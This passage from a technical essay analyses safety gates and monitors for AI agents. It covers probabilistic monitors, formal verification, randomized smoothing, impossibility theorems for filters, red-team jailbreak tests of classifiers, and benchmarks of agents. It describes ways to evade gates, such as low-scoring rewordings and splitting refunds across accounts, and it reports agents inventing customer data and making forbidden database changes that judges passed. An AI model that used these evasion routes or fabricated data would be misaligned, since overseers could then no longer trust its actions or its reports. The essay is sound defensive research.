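Some systems calculate a score that is meant to be a probability from the start. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that an agent's run will stay safe. The monitor reduces each moment of the run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It then counts transitions in recorded runs to learn a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability was 16.85 per cent before a small correction for rare events.

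A refund agent could have a state for conversations in which the customer has changed the card. Suppose that at each step from this state, the agent pays an improper refund with probability 0.02, finishes properly with probability 0.08, and stays in the same state with probability 0.90. The probability *x* of an eventual improper payment satisfies:

`x = 0.02 + 0.90x`, so `x = 0.20`

The probability of staying safe is therefore 0.80. Unlike the classifier's score, the 0.20 probability of becoming unsafe has a definite meaning, but only if the recorded runs resemble future ones and the chosen facts include everything about the past that affects what happens next. If customers who change cards twice are much more dangerous than those who change once, a model that records only whether the card has changed gives the wrong probability for both groups.

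The estimate also requires enough runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that their driving models need 185 to 1,016 recorded runs to estimate the true probability to within 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence. They used 30 per scenario, and acknowledge that this is too few for a formal guarantee. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would cover only sampling error, not errors from a poor choice of facts.

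ProbGuard gave a warning in all seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a violation. On safe drives, it raised no false alarms when it intervened at a probability of staying safe below 0.3, but the false alarm rate was 75 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 100 per cent at 0.7. For household robots, stopping the agent whenever the probability fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe runs from 41 to 3 per cent, but also reduced completed tasks from 59 to 10 per cent. Even when a score is already a probability, the threshold needs to be chosen from measured outcomes.

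### Allowing for shift and shared failures

Instead of assuming that the population stays the same, a designer can build an allowance for change into the score. Eslamimehr does this for an action with an estimated expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. The allowance ε is the share of the probability that might have moved anywhere, including to the worst outcome:

`robust risk = (1 − ε) × estimated loss + ε × worst loss`

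With an allowance of 5 per cent, an estimated loss of 0.02 and a worst loss of 1, the robust risk is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069. This action would pass a limit of 0.05 on its estimated loss but fail the same limit on its robust risk. A larger allowance can only make the gate stricter.

The allowance accounts for 0.05 of the 0.069, so the result depends mostly on a number that someone has to choose. When the worst loss is 1, the robust risk cannot be lower than the allowance. A shop with a limit of 0.01 could therefore allow for a shift of at most 1 per cent, however good its classifier was. The formula also gives no protection if the real shift is larger than the allowance.

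Adding a second detector raises a similar question about assumptions. Suppose the gate releases a harmful refund only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 5 per cent. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But two detectors trained on the same past refunds may both fail on the same new fraud. Eslamimehr allows for a common cause of failure with probability γ and assumes that, when it is absent, the detectors miss independently at their stated rates. If both may fail whenever it is present, the bound is:

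`γ + (1 − γ) × 0.05 × 0.05`

With γ at 1 per cent, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.25 per cent, five times the figure for independent detectors. A third detector with the same miss rate would reduce the bound only to about 1.01 per cent, and adding more detectors could never bring it below 1 per cent. Without any assumption about how the failures are related, the bound is 5 per cent, because the two detectors can't both miss more often than either one does.

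The shop can avoid estimating γ if it has enough labelled cases. It can use the higher of the two detectors' scores as a single risk score and calibrate the threshold on the 999 harmful refunds. Any tendency of the detectors to fail together on those refunds directly affects the threshold. This doesn't account for a common cause of failure that was absent when the shop collected the cases.

### Error rates set by a regulator

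None of these methods establishes that 1 per cent is acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that a public authority should decide this for high-risk systems. They note that the EU's AI Act and the main American and Chinese frameworks require developers to control risk but set no numerical limit. Under their proposal, an authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then have to show statistically that the system's failure rate is below that limit.

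The second step uses existing tools called RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input, runs the network on each version, and records the highest confidence the network gives to a wrong answer. It checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they don't, and uses the fitted curve to estimate how often a change would cause an error. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs from one category and adds a margin for sampling error. Neither tool needs access to the network's internals.

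The fitted curve lets RoMA estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the estimate is reliable only if the assumption of normality holds, and Levy and Perl say it doesn't for every kind of input. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks small enough for an exact count, RoMA's estimates differed from the true values by less than 1 per cent. This is encouraging for moderate failure rates but is little evidence that RoMA would be accurate at the aviation limit Levy and Perl cite as a model, one failure in a billion hours of operation. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, confirming a failure rate of one in a billion with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure.

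RoMA also treats changes to an input as random accidents, and Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from its certificate. The refund threshold has the same limitation, since a thief who learns which requests score low won't submit requests at random.

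## What it would take to prove that a gate resists circumvention

Suppose a thief wants $900 back for a camera that arrived in perfect condition, and words the request so that it scores 0.05. The trace is:

`scored(51, $900, original card, 0.05), paid(51, $900, original card)`

This trace satisfies the threshold rule, even though the shop lost $900. To claim that the gate resists circumvention, the shop would have to prove something about what thieves can achieve.

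### Resistance as a formal claim

Side by side, the two claims are:

`threshold condition: on every trace, paid → the score was at least 0 and below 0.20`

`resistance: for every adversary A in class C, Pr(the gate releases a harmful action while A attacks) ≤ ε`

An *adversary* here is a strategy for choosing what to send to the system, and its choices may depend on the gate's earlier decisions. The class C sets the adversary's limits, such as how many requests it can make, how much computing power it has, and whether it knows the threshold or sees the scores. The bound ε applies to the whole attack, not to each request.

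The threshold condition doesn't define harm independently of the score. The shop might define a harmful refund as one paid to a customer who received the goods as described, which depends on what happened to the camera. If the shop instead defined harmful refunds as those scoring 0.20 or more, any gate that obeyed the threshold rule would be perfectly resistant by definition.

The threshold condition also lacks a quantifier over adversaries. It holds even on traces that an adversary produces, but it guarantees only that the score was low. How often a low-scoring refund is harmful depends on who chooses the requests, so a claim about harm must state which adversaries it covers.

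A gate that refuses everything also resists circumvention, so the shop needs a limit on false refusals too, for example 5 per cent of harmless refunds.

The shop can already prove that its gate resists some kinds of harm. Suppose the shop counts a refund as harmful if the refund exceeds the price of the order, and the gate compares the amount with the shop's own records. A proof that the gate makes this comparison correctly then holds with ε equal to zero for every adversary who can't change the records or bypass the gate. This check uses no learned score, but the shop's records don't show whether the camera worked, so the gate has to rely on the classifier to detect false claims about the camera's condition.

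### Why an average error rate does not carry over

The shop's 1 per cent limit on false admissions depends on exchangeability, which fails when someone chooses requests because they score low. Nine of the 999 harmful calibration cases scored below 0.20. A thief who learned how one of those nine was written and copied it might succeed nearly every time.

If class C places no limit on what an adversary knows, the average is irrelevant. Suppose the classifier always gives the same request the same score. If one harmful request scores below 0.20, some adversary in the class submits it and is certain to succeed. The shop can therefore prove a bound below 1 only by proving that no harmful request scores below 0.20.

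Limiting the adversary's knowledge helps less than it might seem, because an adversary can try more than once. Even if each attempt independently had only a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

`1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63`

To keep the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds at 1 per cent, the shop would need an error rate of about 0.01 per cent per attempt. By the calibration formula, that takes 9,999 harmful cases, none of them below the threshold. At 50 harmful refunds a day, staff would have to investigate every refund for 200 days to find that many. Real attempts also aren't independent, since a thief learns from each refusal. The shop can limit each customer to three attempts, but this restricts a thief only if opening a new account is difficult.

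### Proving that a score stays high throughout a region

A proof about the worst case has to cover every input in some set, and researchers have developed such proofs for neural networks. Let *x₀* be a known harmful request, written as a list of numbers. The shop would want to prove that every input close to it also scores too high for release:

`for every x with distance(x, x₀) ≤ d: score(x) ≥ 0.20`

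The set of inputs within distance *d* of *x₀* is called a *neighbourhood* of *x₀*. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how verifiers try to prove claims about a neighbourhood. They usually calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each number inside the network. If the final range for the score is entirely at or above 0.20, the claim is proved.

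The ranges can become too wide. In one of their examples, two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds them. The second input cancels out, leaving twice the first, so the true range is −2 to 2. A verifier that tracks only ranges computes a range of −2 to 2 for both the sum and the difference, treats them as independent, and gets −4 to 4 for the result. A method that tracks how each number depends on the original inputs gets the exact range, but takes more computation.

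Ranges that are too wide can leave a true claim unproved, although they never produce a false proof. A verifier can settle such cases by splitting the neighbourhood into smaller pieces and checking each one. For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, this verification problem is NP-complete, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the test problems included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the networks closest to those used for language were much smaller. Two vision transformers, which share the basic design of language models, had about 70,000 parameters, and a sentence classifier had about 4,000. For the transformers, the neighbourhood allowed each colour value to change by at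 most 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

Larger neighbourhoods are harder to certify. One classifier of small photographs, trained to be easy to verify, labelled 84 per cent of test images correctly, and the winning tool proved that 66 per cent stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255. For the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Eight of the 13 verification tools also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once.

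Memory also limits verification, because the common tools must fit the network's weights and their own working data on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two processors and cut peak memory use by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks, with identical results. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies how sensitive some internal components of a 1.1-billion-parameter language model are to small changes, but states that it gives no formal guarantee covering all inputs to a real model.

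These methods would be most useful to the shop if its classifier read a few numbers instead of free text. Ladner and colleagues include networks that use five measurements to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, and the claims to be proved cover ranges of those measurements. A refund classifier that read only the amount, the age of the account and the number of earlier refunds would be about as small. A verifier might prove that it gives a score of at least 0.20 to every refund over $500 from an account less than a week old. The proof would hold for any thief with such an account.

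### Certificates for classifiers that read text

A text classifier usually begins by turning the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For the sentence classifier in the competition, the researchers generated variants of a sentence by changing characters or words and by having a language model rephrase it. They computed an embedding of 30 numbers for each variant and found the smallest box containing all the embeddings. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof covers only the small network that takes the embedding as input, not the much larger model that produces it.

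Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied a similar method to classifiers that screen text for toxic content. They trained three, the largest based on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They verified only the last step, which multiplies each number *xᵢ* in the model's final internal representation by a weight *wᵢ*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1. If each number lies between a lower limit *lᵢ* and an upper limit *uᵢ*, the lowest possible total is:

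`z_min = b + the sum over i of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)`

A higher total always gives a higher score, so if the score at *z_min* is above the threshold, so is the score at every point in the box. For example, take weights of 2 and −1, a constant of −1, and a box in which the first number runs from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.4. The lowest total is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4, which converts to a score of 0.40, so every point in the box fails the shop's threshold of 0.20. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time, even for a large model.

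Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the representations of 10,000 toxic prompts. For every classifier and every way of drawing the boxes, they found points inside the boxes that scored below the threshold for toxicity. Some points in a box may not correspond to any text, so this result alone does not show that the classifiers fail in practice. But some of the original toxic prompts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold tested, including a set of thresholds low enough to catch all 100 toxic prompts in a smaller test set. The Llama classifier gave some of the 10,000 prompts very low scores even though it had labelled 98.5 per cent of the smaller set correctly.

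A successful proof for the Llama classifier would also have covered few toxic prompts, because its single box contained the representations of only 23 per cent of those the researchers had held out. Kezins and colleagues also fitted probability distributions to the toxic prompts and calculated how much of each distribution lay above the threshold. At the thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90 per cent for the GPT-2 classifier, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. Like the shop's 1 per cent, these figures are averages over a population, so they don't bound what an adversary can do.

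### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* changes the classifier to make it easier to certify. The gate makes many random variations of the request, scores each one, and uses the average:

`S(x) = average of score(x′) over random variations x′ of x`

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to text classification and text safety. The certificate is a proof that the average stays on the correct side of a cut-off for every text within a distance *d* of the original. For the refund gate, the cut-off would be 0.20.

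A simple version shows where the proof comes from. Suppose the gate hides each word with probability 0.9, independently, before scoring. If a thief replaces *d* words of a harmful request, the gate hides all of the replaced words with probability 0.9ᵈ. In those cases the classifier reads exactly what it would have read before. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the average can fall by at most:

`1 − 0.9ᵈ`

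For a harmful request with an average score of 0.60, replacing four words can lower the average by at most 0.34, to 0.26, so the gate still holds the refund. Replacing five could lower it by 0.41, to 0.19, so the certificate covers only replacements of up to four words, including ones nobody has thought of.

The drawback is that the classifier receives only about one word in ten. If the gate hid only half the words, replacing a single word could lower the average by 0.5, and the certificate would cover no changes. The gate also has to estimate the average from a limited number of variations, so *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states its guarantee at a chosen confidence level.

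The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the size of the model affects only the compute needed to run it many times. The size of the neighbourhood limits the proof more than compute does. *CluCERT* (2025) describes its method, which hides some words and substitutes similar ones, as tolerating sparse word-level changes.

### Why a neighbourhood is not the set of all rewordings

A thief can rewrite a whole message without changing what it asks for. "The lamp was broken when I opened the box" and "my order turned up smashed" make the same claim but share no words, so a certificate that covers four word replacements in one doesn't cover the other. A neighbourhood counted in words therefore leaves out many rewordings. It also includes texts with a different meaning, since replacing one word turns "the lamp never arrived" into "the lamp finally arrived".

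Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A proof about a box around the variants a researcher generated doesn't cover variants outside it, and no theorem guarantees that all rewordings fall inside. Kezins and colleagues describe defining a manageable and meaningful neighbourhood for text as an open problem.

The shape of the region matters too. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared plain neighbourhoods with regions built from sets of five paraphrases, in a very small language model. The paraphrase regions distinguished two of the model's components that the plain neighbourhoods couldn't. This is a reason to build regions from paraphrases, but each region came from only five sentences.

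### When no efficient filter exists

Better verifiers might certify larger models and regions. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a suitable filter always exists in the first place. They consider a filter that reads prompts before they reach a language model and rejects those that would lead to harmful output. Their main theorem has four assumptions:

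- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Once deployed, the filter doesn't have full access to the model's internal structure and parameters.
- Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter must accept them with high probability.
- *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve.

Under these assumptions, there exist a model and an adversary for which no such filter can distinguish the adversary's prompts from innocent ones. Informally, the model has enough time to recover the request from such a prompt, but the filter does not. A filter that accepts 99 per cent of innocent prompts must therefore accept about 99 per cent of the adversary's. In the definition of resistance, ε could not be much below 0.99 for any class of adversaries that includes this one.

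Ball and colleagues also study filters that read the model's output. They define harm by an *oracle*, a function that gives the true harmfulness of each output and that neither the model nor the filter can access while running. The oracle supplies the independent definition of harm that the threshold condition lacks. They prove that for every model there are a second model and an oracle such that the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result applies only where harm is hard to judge from the output, because otherwise a filter could check for it.

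Letting the filter edit prompts doesn't always solve the problem. Ball and colleagues connect this case to *watermarks*, hidden marks that identify a model's text. If some watermark survives a certain class of edits, there is a model for which a filter limited to those edits can't make all prompts safe.

Unlike Pérez-Acle's theorem about programs, these results apply to systems that always finish, but they depend on unproved cryptographic assumptions and establish only that some models can't be filtered. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes led to real attacks. Their theorems show that no method of building filters outside the model works for every model. They conclude more broadly that safety can't come from such filters, but a particular model might still have a good one.

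The main theorem also doesn't cover filters that have as much computing power as the model or can read its internal state, or adversaries more limited than the one in the proof. The shop can also restrict what reaches the gate. The proof about prompts requires a large variety of innocent texts, and a refund request with four fields varies far less than free text, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to a gate that reads only those fields. However, such a gate also has less evidence about whether the customer is lying.

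### What adversarial testing measures

Without a proof, developers hire people to attack their classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports such tests at the AI company Anthropic. Participants tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when one approach got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Language models graded the answers against written criteria, so harm was measured separately from the classifier's score, as it is in the formal definition.

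| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system begins with a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal state, a kind of access that the main theorem of Ball and colleagues rules out. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found no single approach that got it to answer all eight questions in the required detail. In a month's trial on real traffic, it would have refused only 0.05 per cent of queries, so its resistance didn't come from refusing everything.

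The last row is weaker evidence of an improvement than it looks. If the final system had the same underlying rate of vulnerabilities as the two-stage system above it, and each was found independently of the others, testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48 per cent of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, this would happen about 12 per cent of the time. Attempts by the same person aren't independent, which makes the comparison even less certain.

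Whether a gate survives a test also depends on who tests it. No participant in the paid programme found an approach that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found such approaches, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the oldest design as a defence against approaches that work across many questions. That design also did well in early tests, but Cunningham and colleagues found new weaknesses when they tested it further.

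Government testers have also found that safeguards are becoming harder to circumvent but can still be circumvented. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Between two models released six months apart, the expert effort needed to circumvent safeguards for certain kinds of malicious request rose by a factor of 40, which the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes as an increase from minutes to several hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's testers had recently got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

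Tests like these estimate how much work an attack takes a particular group of people, with the tools and knowledge they had at the time. This is useful to the shop because few thieves would spend 30 hours of skilled work on a $48 refund, although they might spend that long on a method that works on every order.

The shop could turn a test into a limited statistical claim by treating each tester, not each attempt, as one trial. Suppose it recruits 30 testers at random from a population, gives each of them a day, and none succeeds. It can be 95 per cent confident that at most 9.5 per cent of that population would succeed in a day. This bound describes the average member of the population, but resistance requires a bound for every member, including the most skilled. It also applies only to people like the testers. Even if the true share were 1 per cent, there would be a 63 per cent chance that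 at least one of 100 such people would succeed, and that person could pass the method on to the others.

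## From permitted actions to a safe task and a safe system

The refund gate checks each request separately, so many small refunds to one account can add up to a large loss. If a customer uses one account to claim $40 back on each of 30 cheap orders, and every request scores 0.15, the gate releases all 30 refunds, for a total of $1,200.

### Keeping a running total

The shop could also limit the total score of each account's refunds. A plain sum would reach 1.05 at the seventh refund, so a limit of 1.0 would stop the thief there. However, a plain sum never falls, so honest customers who shopped for long enough would reach the limit too. Eslamimehr uses a total that fades, called *decayed evidence*:

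`new total = ρ × old total + w × r`

Here *r* is the risk of the latest event, *w* is a weight for the reliability of the evidence, and ρ is the share of the old total that remains after each step. The total starts at zero. The formula leaves ρ and the limit for the operator to choose. Suppose the shop keeps 90 per cent of the old total at each refund, gives every score full weight, and releases a refund only if the new total is at most 1.0:

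| Refund | 90% of the old total | New total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.150 | release |
| 2nd | 0.135 | 0.285 | release |
| 5th | 0.464 | 0.614 | release |
| 10th | 0.827 | 0.977 | release |
| 11th | 0.879 | 1.029 | hold |

The thief gets $400 instead of $1,200. The new condition depends only on past events, so the gate can enforce it. A proof by induction can cover it if the model also records the total. As with the limit of one refund per order, the gate must read and update the total in one operation.

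A thief can avoid passing the limit by keeping each refund's score low. If an account repeats the same score *r*, its total approaches `r / (1 − ρ)` but never passes it. For scores of 0.15 this ceiling is 1.5, which is above the limit of 1.0, but for scores of 0.10 it is exactly 1.0, so the gate would release any number of those refunds. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would still let a thief repeat scores of 0.05 indefinitely.

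The shop also has to decide what counts as a step. If each refund is a step, a thief can follow every refund that scores 0.15 with a trivial one that scores 0.01, so the total fades between the larger refunds and never rises above 0.84. If each day is a step, the thief can claim one refund every other day, and the total levels off at 0.79. Eslamimehr keeps a separate total for each session, so a thief could reset it by starting a new session. A total for each account is harder to reset, but a thief can still spread refunds across 30 accounts, each with a total that starts at zero.

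A limit in dollars avoids some of these problems. If no account can receive more than $300 in any 30 days, the shop can prove a bound on its losses to each account without relying on the classifier. The limit also applies to honest customers, so someone who returns a $900 camera would need a manager to approve the refund.

Other harm depends on the order of actions, so a total won't detect it. *SafeMind* (2025), a study of language-model agents that control robots, gives the example of a cook who turns on the stove before filling the pot. Both actions are acceptable, but in that order they heat an empty pot. The study distinguishes rules about states, rules that one action must come before another, and rules that an action must happen within a time limit. The shop could require the customer to confirm any recent change of card before it sends a refund to "the card on file". Someone has to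 think of each such rule, whereas a total also applies to combinations that nobody anticipated.

### Error rates over a long task

The risk from repeated attempts also grows within a single task. If a compromised agent attempts 50 harmful refunds during one job, and the gate releases each with an independent probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one release is `1 − 0.99⁵⁰`, or 39.5 per cent. If each attempt still has a 1 per cent chance of release but the outcomes are not independent, the chance of at least one release could be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent. It would be 1 per cent if the gate always released all 50 or none, and 50 per cent if it never released more than one per job.

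Errors are likely to occur together, because an agent or a thief can repeat a wording that worked. Eslamimehr gives a formula for two detectors that also applies to two refunds. If each has probability *p* of release and the correlation between the errors is *c*, then:

`Pr(both released) = p² + c × p(1 − p)`

With *p* at 1 per cent and no correlation, the gate releases both harmful refunds 0.01 per cent of the time and at least one of them 1.99 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.5 raises the first figure to 0.51 per cent and lowers the second to 1.50 per cent, so losses are less frequent but tend to be larger.

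The 39.5 per cent applies to a job with 50 harmful attempts. In an ordinary job of 50 refunds, where the shop's usual 0.5 per cent are harmful, the expected number of harmful releases is 50 × 0.005 × 0.01, or 0.0025. This calculation doesn't assume independence, because expected numbers can be added whether or not the events are related.

### Tasks completed safely

A gate may stop most harmful actions while the agent still completes few tasks properly. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. The agents look up and change database records, and written policies set out what they must do first.

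The researchers compared three designs. In the first, a language model called the tools directly, with no gate. In the second, the model also planned each step and checked each proposed action, using general instructions. The third added the benchmark's policy rules to the instructions for the check. They tested each design with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and the same model filled all the roles. Running 165 tasks three times for each design and model gave 2,970 conversations.

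A task counted as a *safe success* if the database ended in the correct state and the agent committed no violations. The three kinds of violation were changing a record before verifying the customer's identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit confirmation, and inventing data such as a customer number.

The gate intercepted 94.1 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals in the shop tasks. Even so, safe successes stayed below 5 per cent in most settings:

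| Model and tasks | Completed, no gate | Completed safely, no gate | Completed, gate with policy | Completed safely, gate with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Without a gate, the rate of safe success was between 0 and 2.6 per cent, and neither gated design lowered it in any of the four settings. The table therefore doesn't show that the gate caused the low rate. Overall completion was also low, which limited how many tasks could end in safe success.

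In the shop tasks, most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations were invented data, which appeared in 93.7 per cent of its conversations. In one conversation without a gate, a customer was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the database accepted the search, and the benchmark recorded a success. The gate may have been unable to stop such searches, because its printed instructions required it to approve every tool that searches for data. This might explain why nearly every conversation still contained a violation even though the gate intercepted 94 per cent of the proposals that counted as non-compliant.

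Sah and colleagues propose, but did not test, a stricter gate that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. The refund gate could make this check with ordinary code, without a language model.

Blocking sometimes worked as intended. In one airline task, a customer asked for a full refund on a flight, claiming to have booked it ten hours earlier. The database showed that the booking was more than 24 hours old, and the ticket was no longer refundable. The agent tried to issue the refund anyway, and the gate blocked it. The agent then explained the policy, held to it when the customer objected, and passed the conversation to a person.

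The design was not fail-closed, which is an unusual weakness. If the gate rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 gated conversations. When the researchers counted those conversations as failures, the number of successes fell by only one, so the rule had little effect on the main result.

Giving the agents more turns didn't help much either. In a separate test on the shop tasks, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased GPT-OSS-20B's completion rate from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent, and limits up to 80 turns brought no further gain. Safe success stayed near zero throughout.

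Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" mainly to mean the extra computation that checking requires. The gated designs called the model 1.6 to 2.2 times as often as the ungated one and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Some of this increase came from the separate planning step rather than the gate.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues use the same term for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely, and call it the most consequential single-study finding in their review. They also rate the certainty of the evidence "Very Low", the lowest of four grades. They took off one grade for study limitations, including the lack of confidence intervals on the main figures, one because the evidence covers only one narrow kind of task, and one because it comes from a single study.

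Their summary of the claim, that enforcement reduces safe success, is stronger than the original results support. They also attribute the gap to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes. But without a gate, all of GPT-OSS-20B's successful runs included violations, so blocking can't have first driven the agent to unsafe routes.

The review cites two other benchmarks as showing a similar pattern. One of them, *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 agents on 1,312 tasks involving websites, phones and simulated robots. The users had no harmful intentions, but the tasks contained hazards, such as a risk of leaking private data. The best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks safely. In the worst case, an agent both completed the task and did something unsafe 41 per cent of the time. These results support the distinction between completing a task and completing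 it safely, but they provide no evidence about the effect of a gate, because nothing blocked the agents' actions.

Results on the other benchmark, *SafeMind*, are more hopeful. It has 5,558 test cases, each pairing an instruction with an image. The researchers built an agent that checks the task, the plan and each action against a collection of safety knowledge, then revises anything unsafe. It was considerably safer than the agents they compared it with and completed a similar share of tasks. A language model graded the action sequences the agents wrote, so the test didn't include the later consequences of blocking an action.

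A system can also guide an agent towards a permitted action instead of only blocking forbidden ones. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which applies rules about the order of actions while the model is writing its tool call. In tests on shop and airline tasks, it raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and its task performance from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. This suggests that the verifier tax can be avoided, although the models and methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

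Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is sound, complete and scalable while also capturing the intended meaning of the rules and keeping the agent useful. They rated the support for seven of the field's nine main claims "Very Low", two "Moderate" and none "High". The two rated "Moderate", neither of which concerns gates, are that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a large safety benchmark and that language models usually write well-formed temporal logic. The review also has weaknesses. One person did the original screening, and a later check found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

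### When evaluators disagree

All these results depend on how someone decides whether an agent behaved safely. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares several methods on 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, which also has airline and shop tasks. The benchmark scores an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one. Companies usually have no correct answer to compare with, so they often ask a language model to judge the conversation.

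The language-model judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 per cent of conversations. The judge read the conversation, which could be polite and orderly even if the agent had made a forbidden change to the database.

Two people independently labelled 120 conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change that the policy didn't allow. The judge passed at least ten of these, even when given the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger model passed six. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

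A simple program caught all 11 without using a language model. It checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change had occurred. The shop couldn't run this exact check on real customers' requests, because the check relied on the benchmark to specify whether a change was needed. But the shop could compare payments with warehouse records, which would reveal more than the tone of the conversation.

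Im also tested gates that checked evidence before a change, asked the agent to correct rejected changes, or handed the conversation to a person. Without gates, 11.1 per cent of conversations contained a forbidden change, and adding gates didn't reduce this significantly. In the cases Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary of evidence they received left out details such as the order's status and whether the customer had logged in. Proving that the gates applied their rules correctly to the summary would not have revealed this problem.

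These results are also a reason for caution about the verifier tax figures. Sah and colleagues identified violations with a fixed program and cross-checked the results with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models they were testing. The program should give repeatable counts, but human labels would be better evidence that it identified violations correctly.

### What a proof about harm would need

The shop's proofs so far concern scores, payments and totals. A proof that the system is safe in the everyday sense would have to concern harm, which the gate can't observe before it pays. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe what such a proof requires in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposal has three parts:

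- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects in that model are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model

The guarantee may be a probability instead of a certainty. For a gate, the claim to prove could be:

`for every behaviour the gate allows: Pr(unacceptable harm in the world model) ≤ ε`

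Suppose the shop pays refunds only after the warehouse scans a returned parcel. The world model assumes that, for every refund, there is at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a scanned parcel doesn't contain the item. The specification defines harm as paying for an item that the customer has kept, and limits the expected loss to $10,000 a day. If the gate caps refunds at $1,000 each and 10,000 a day, the proof is short:

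`expected daily loss ≤ 10,000 × 0.001 × $1,000 = $10,000`

Unlike the threshold rule, this claim is about money the shop loses, and it covers anything the agent might propose. But the scanner reads only the label on the box. If thieves send back 50 camera boxes a day with bricks inside and claim $900 for each, the shop loses $45,000 a day. The calculation is correct, but it relies on the model's false assumption that a scanned box contains the camera on its label.

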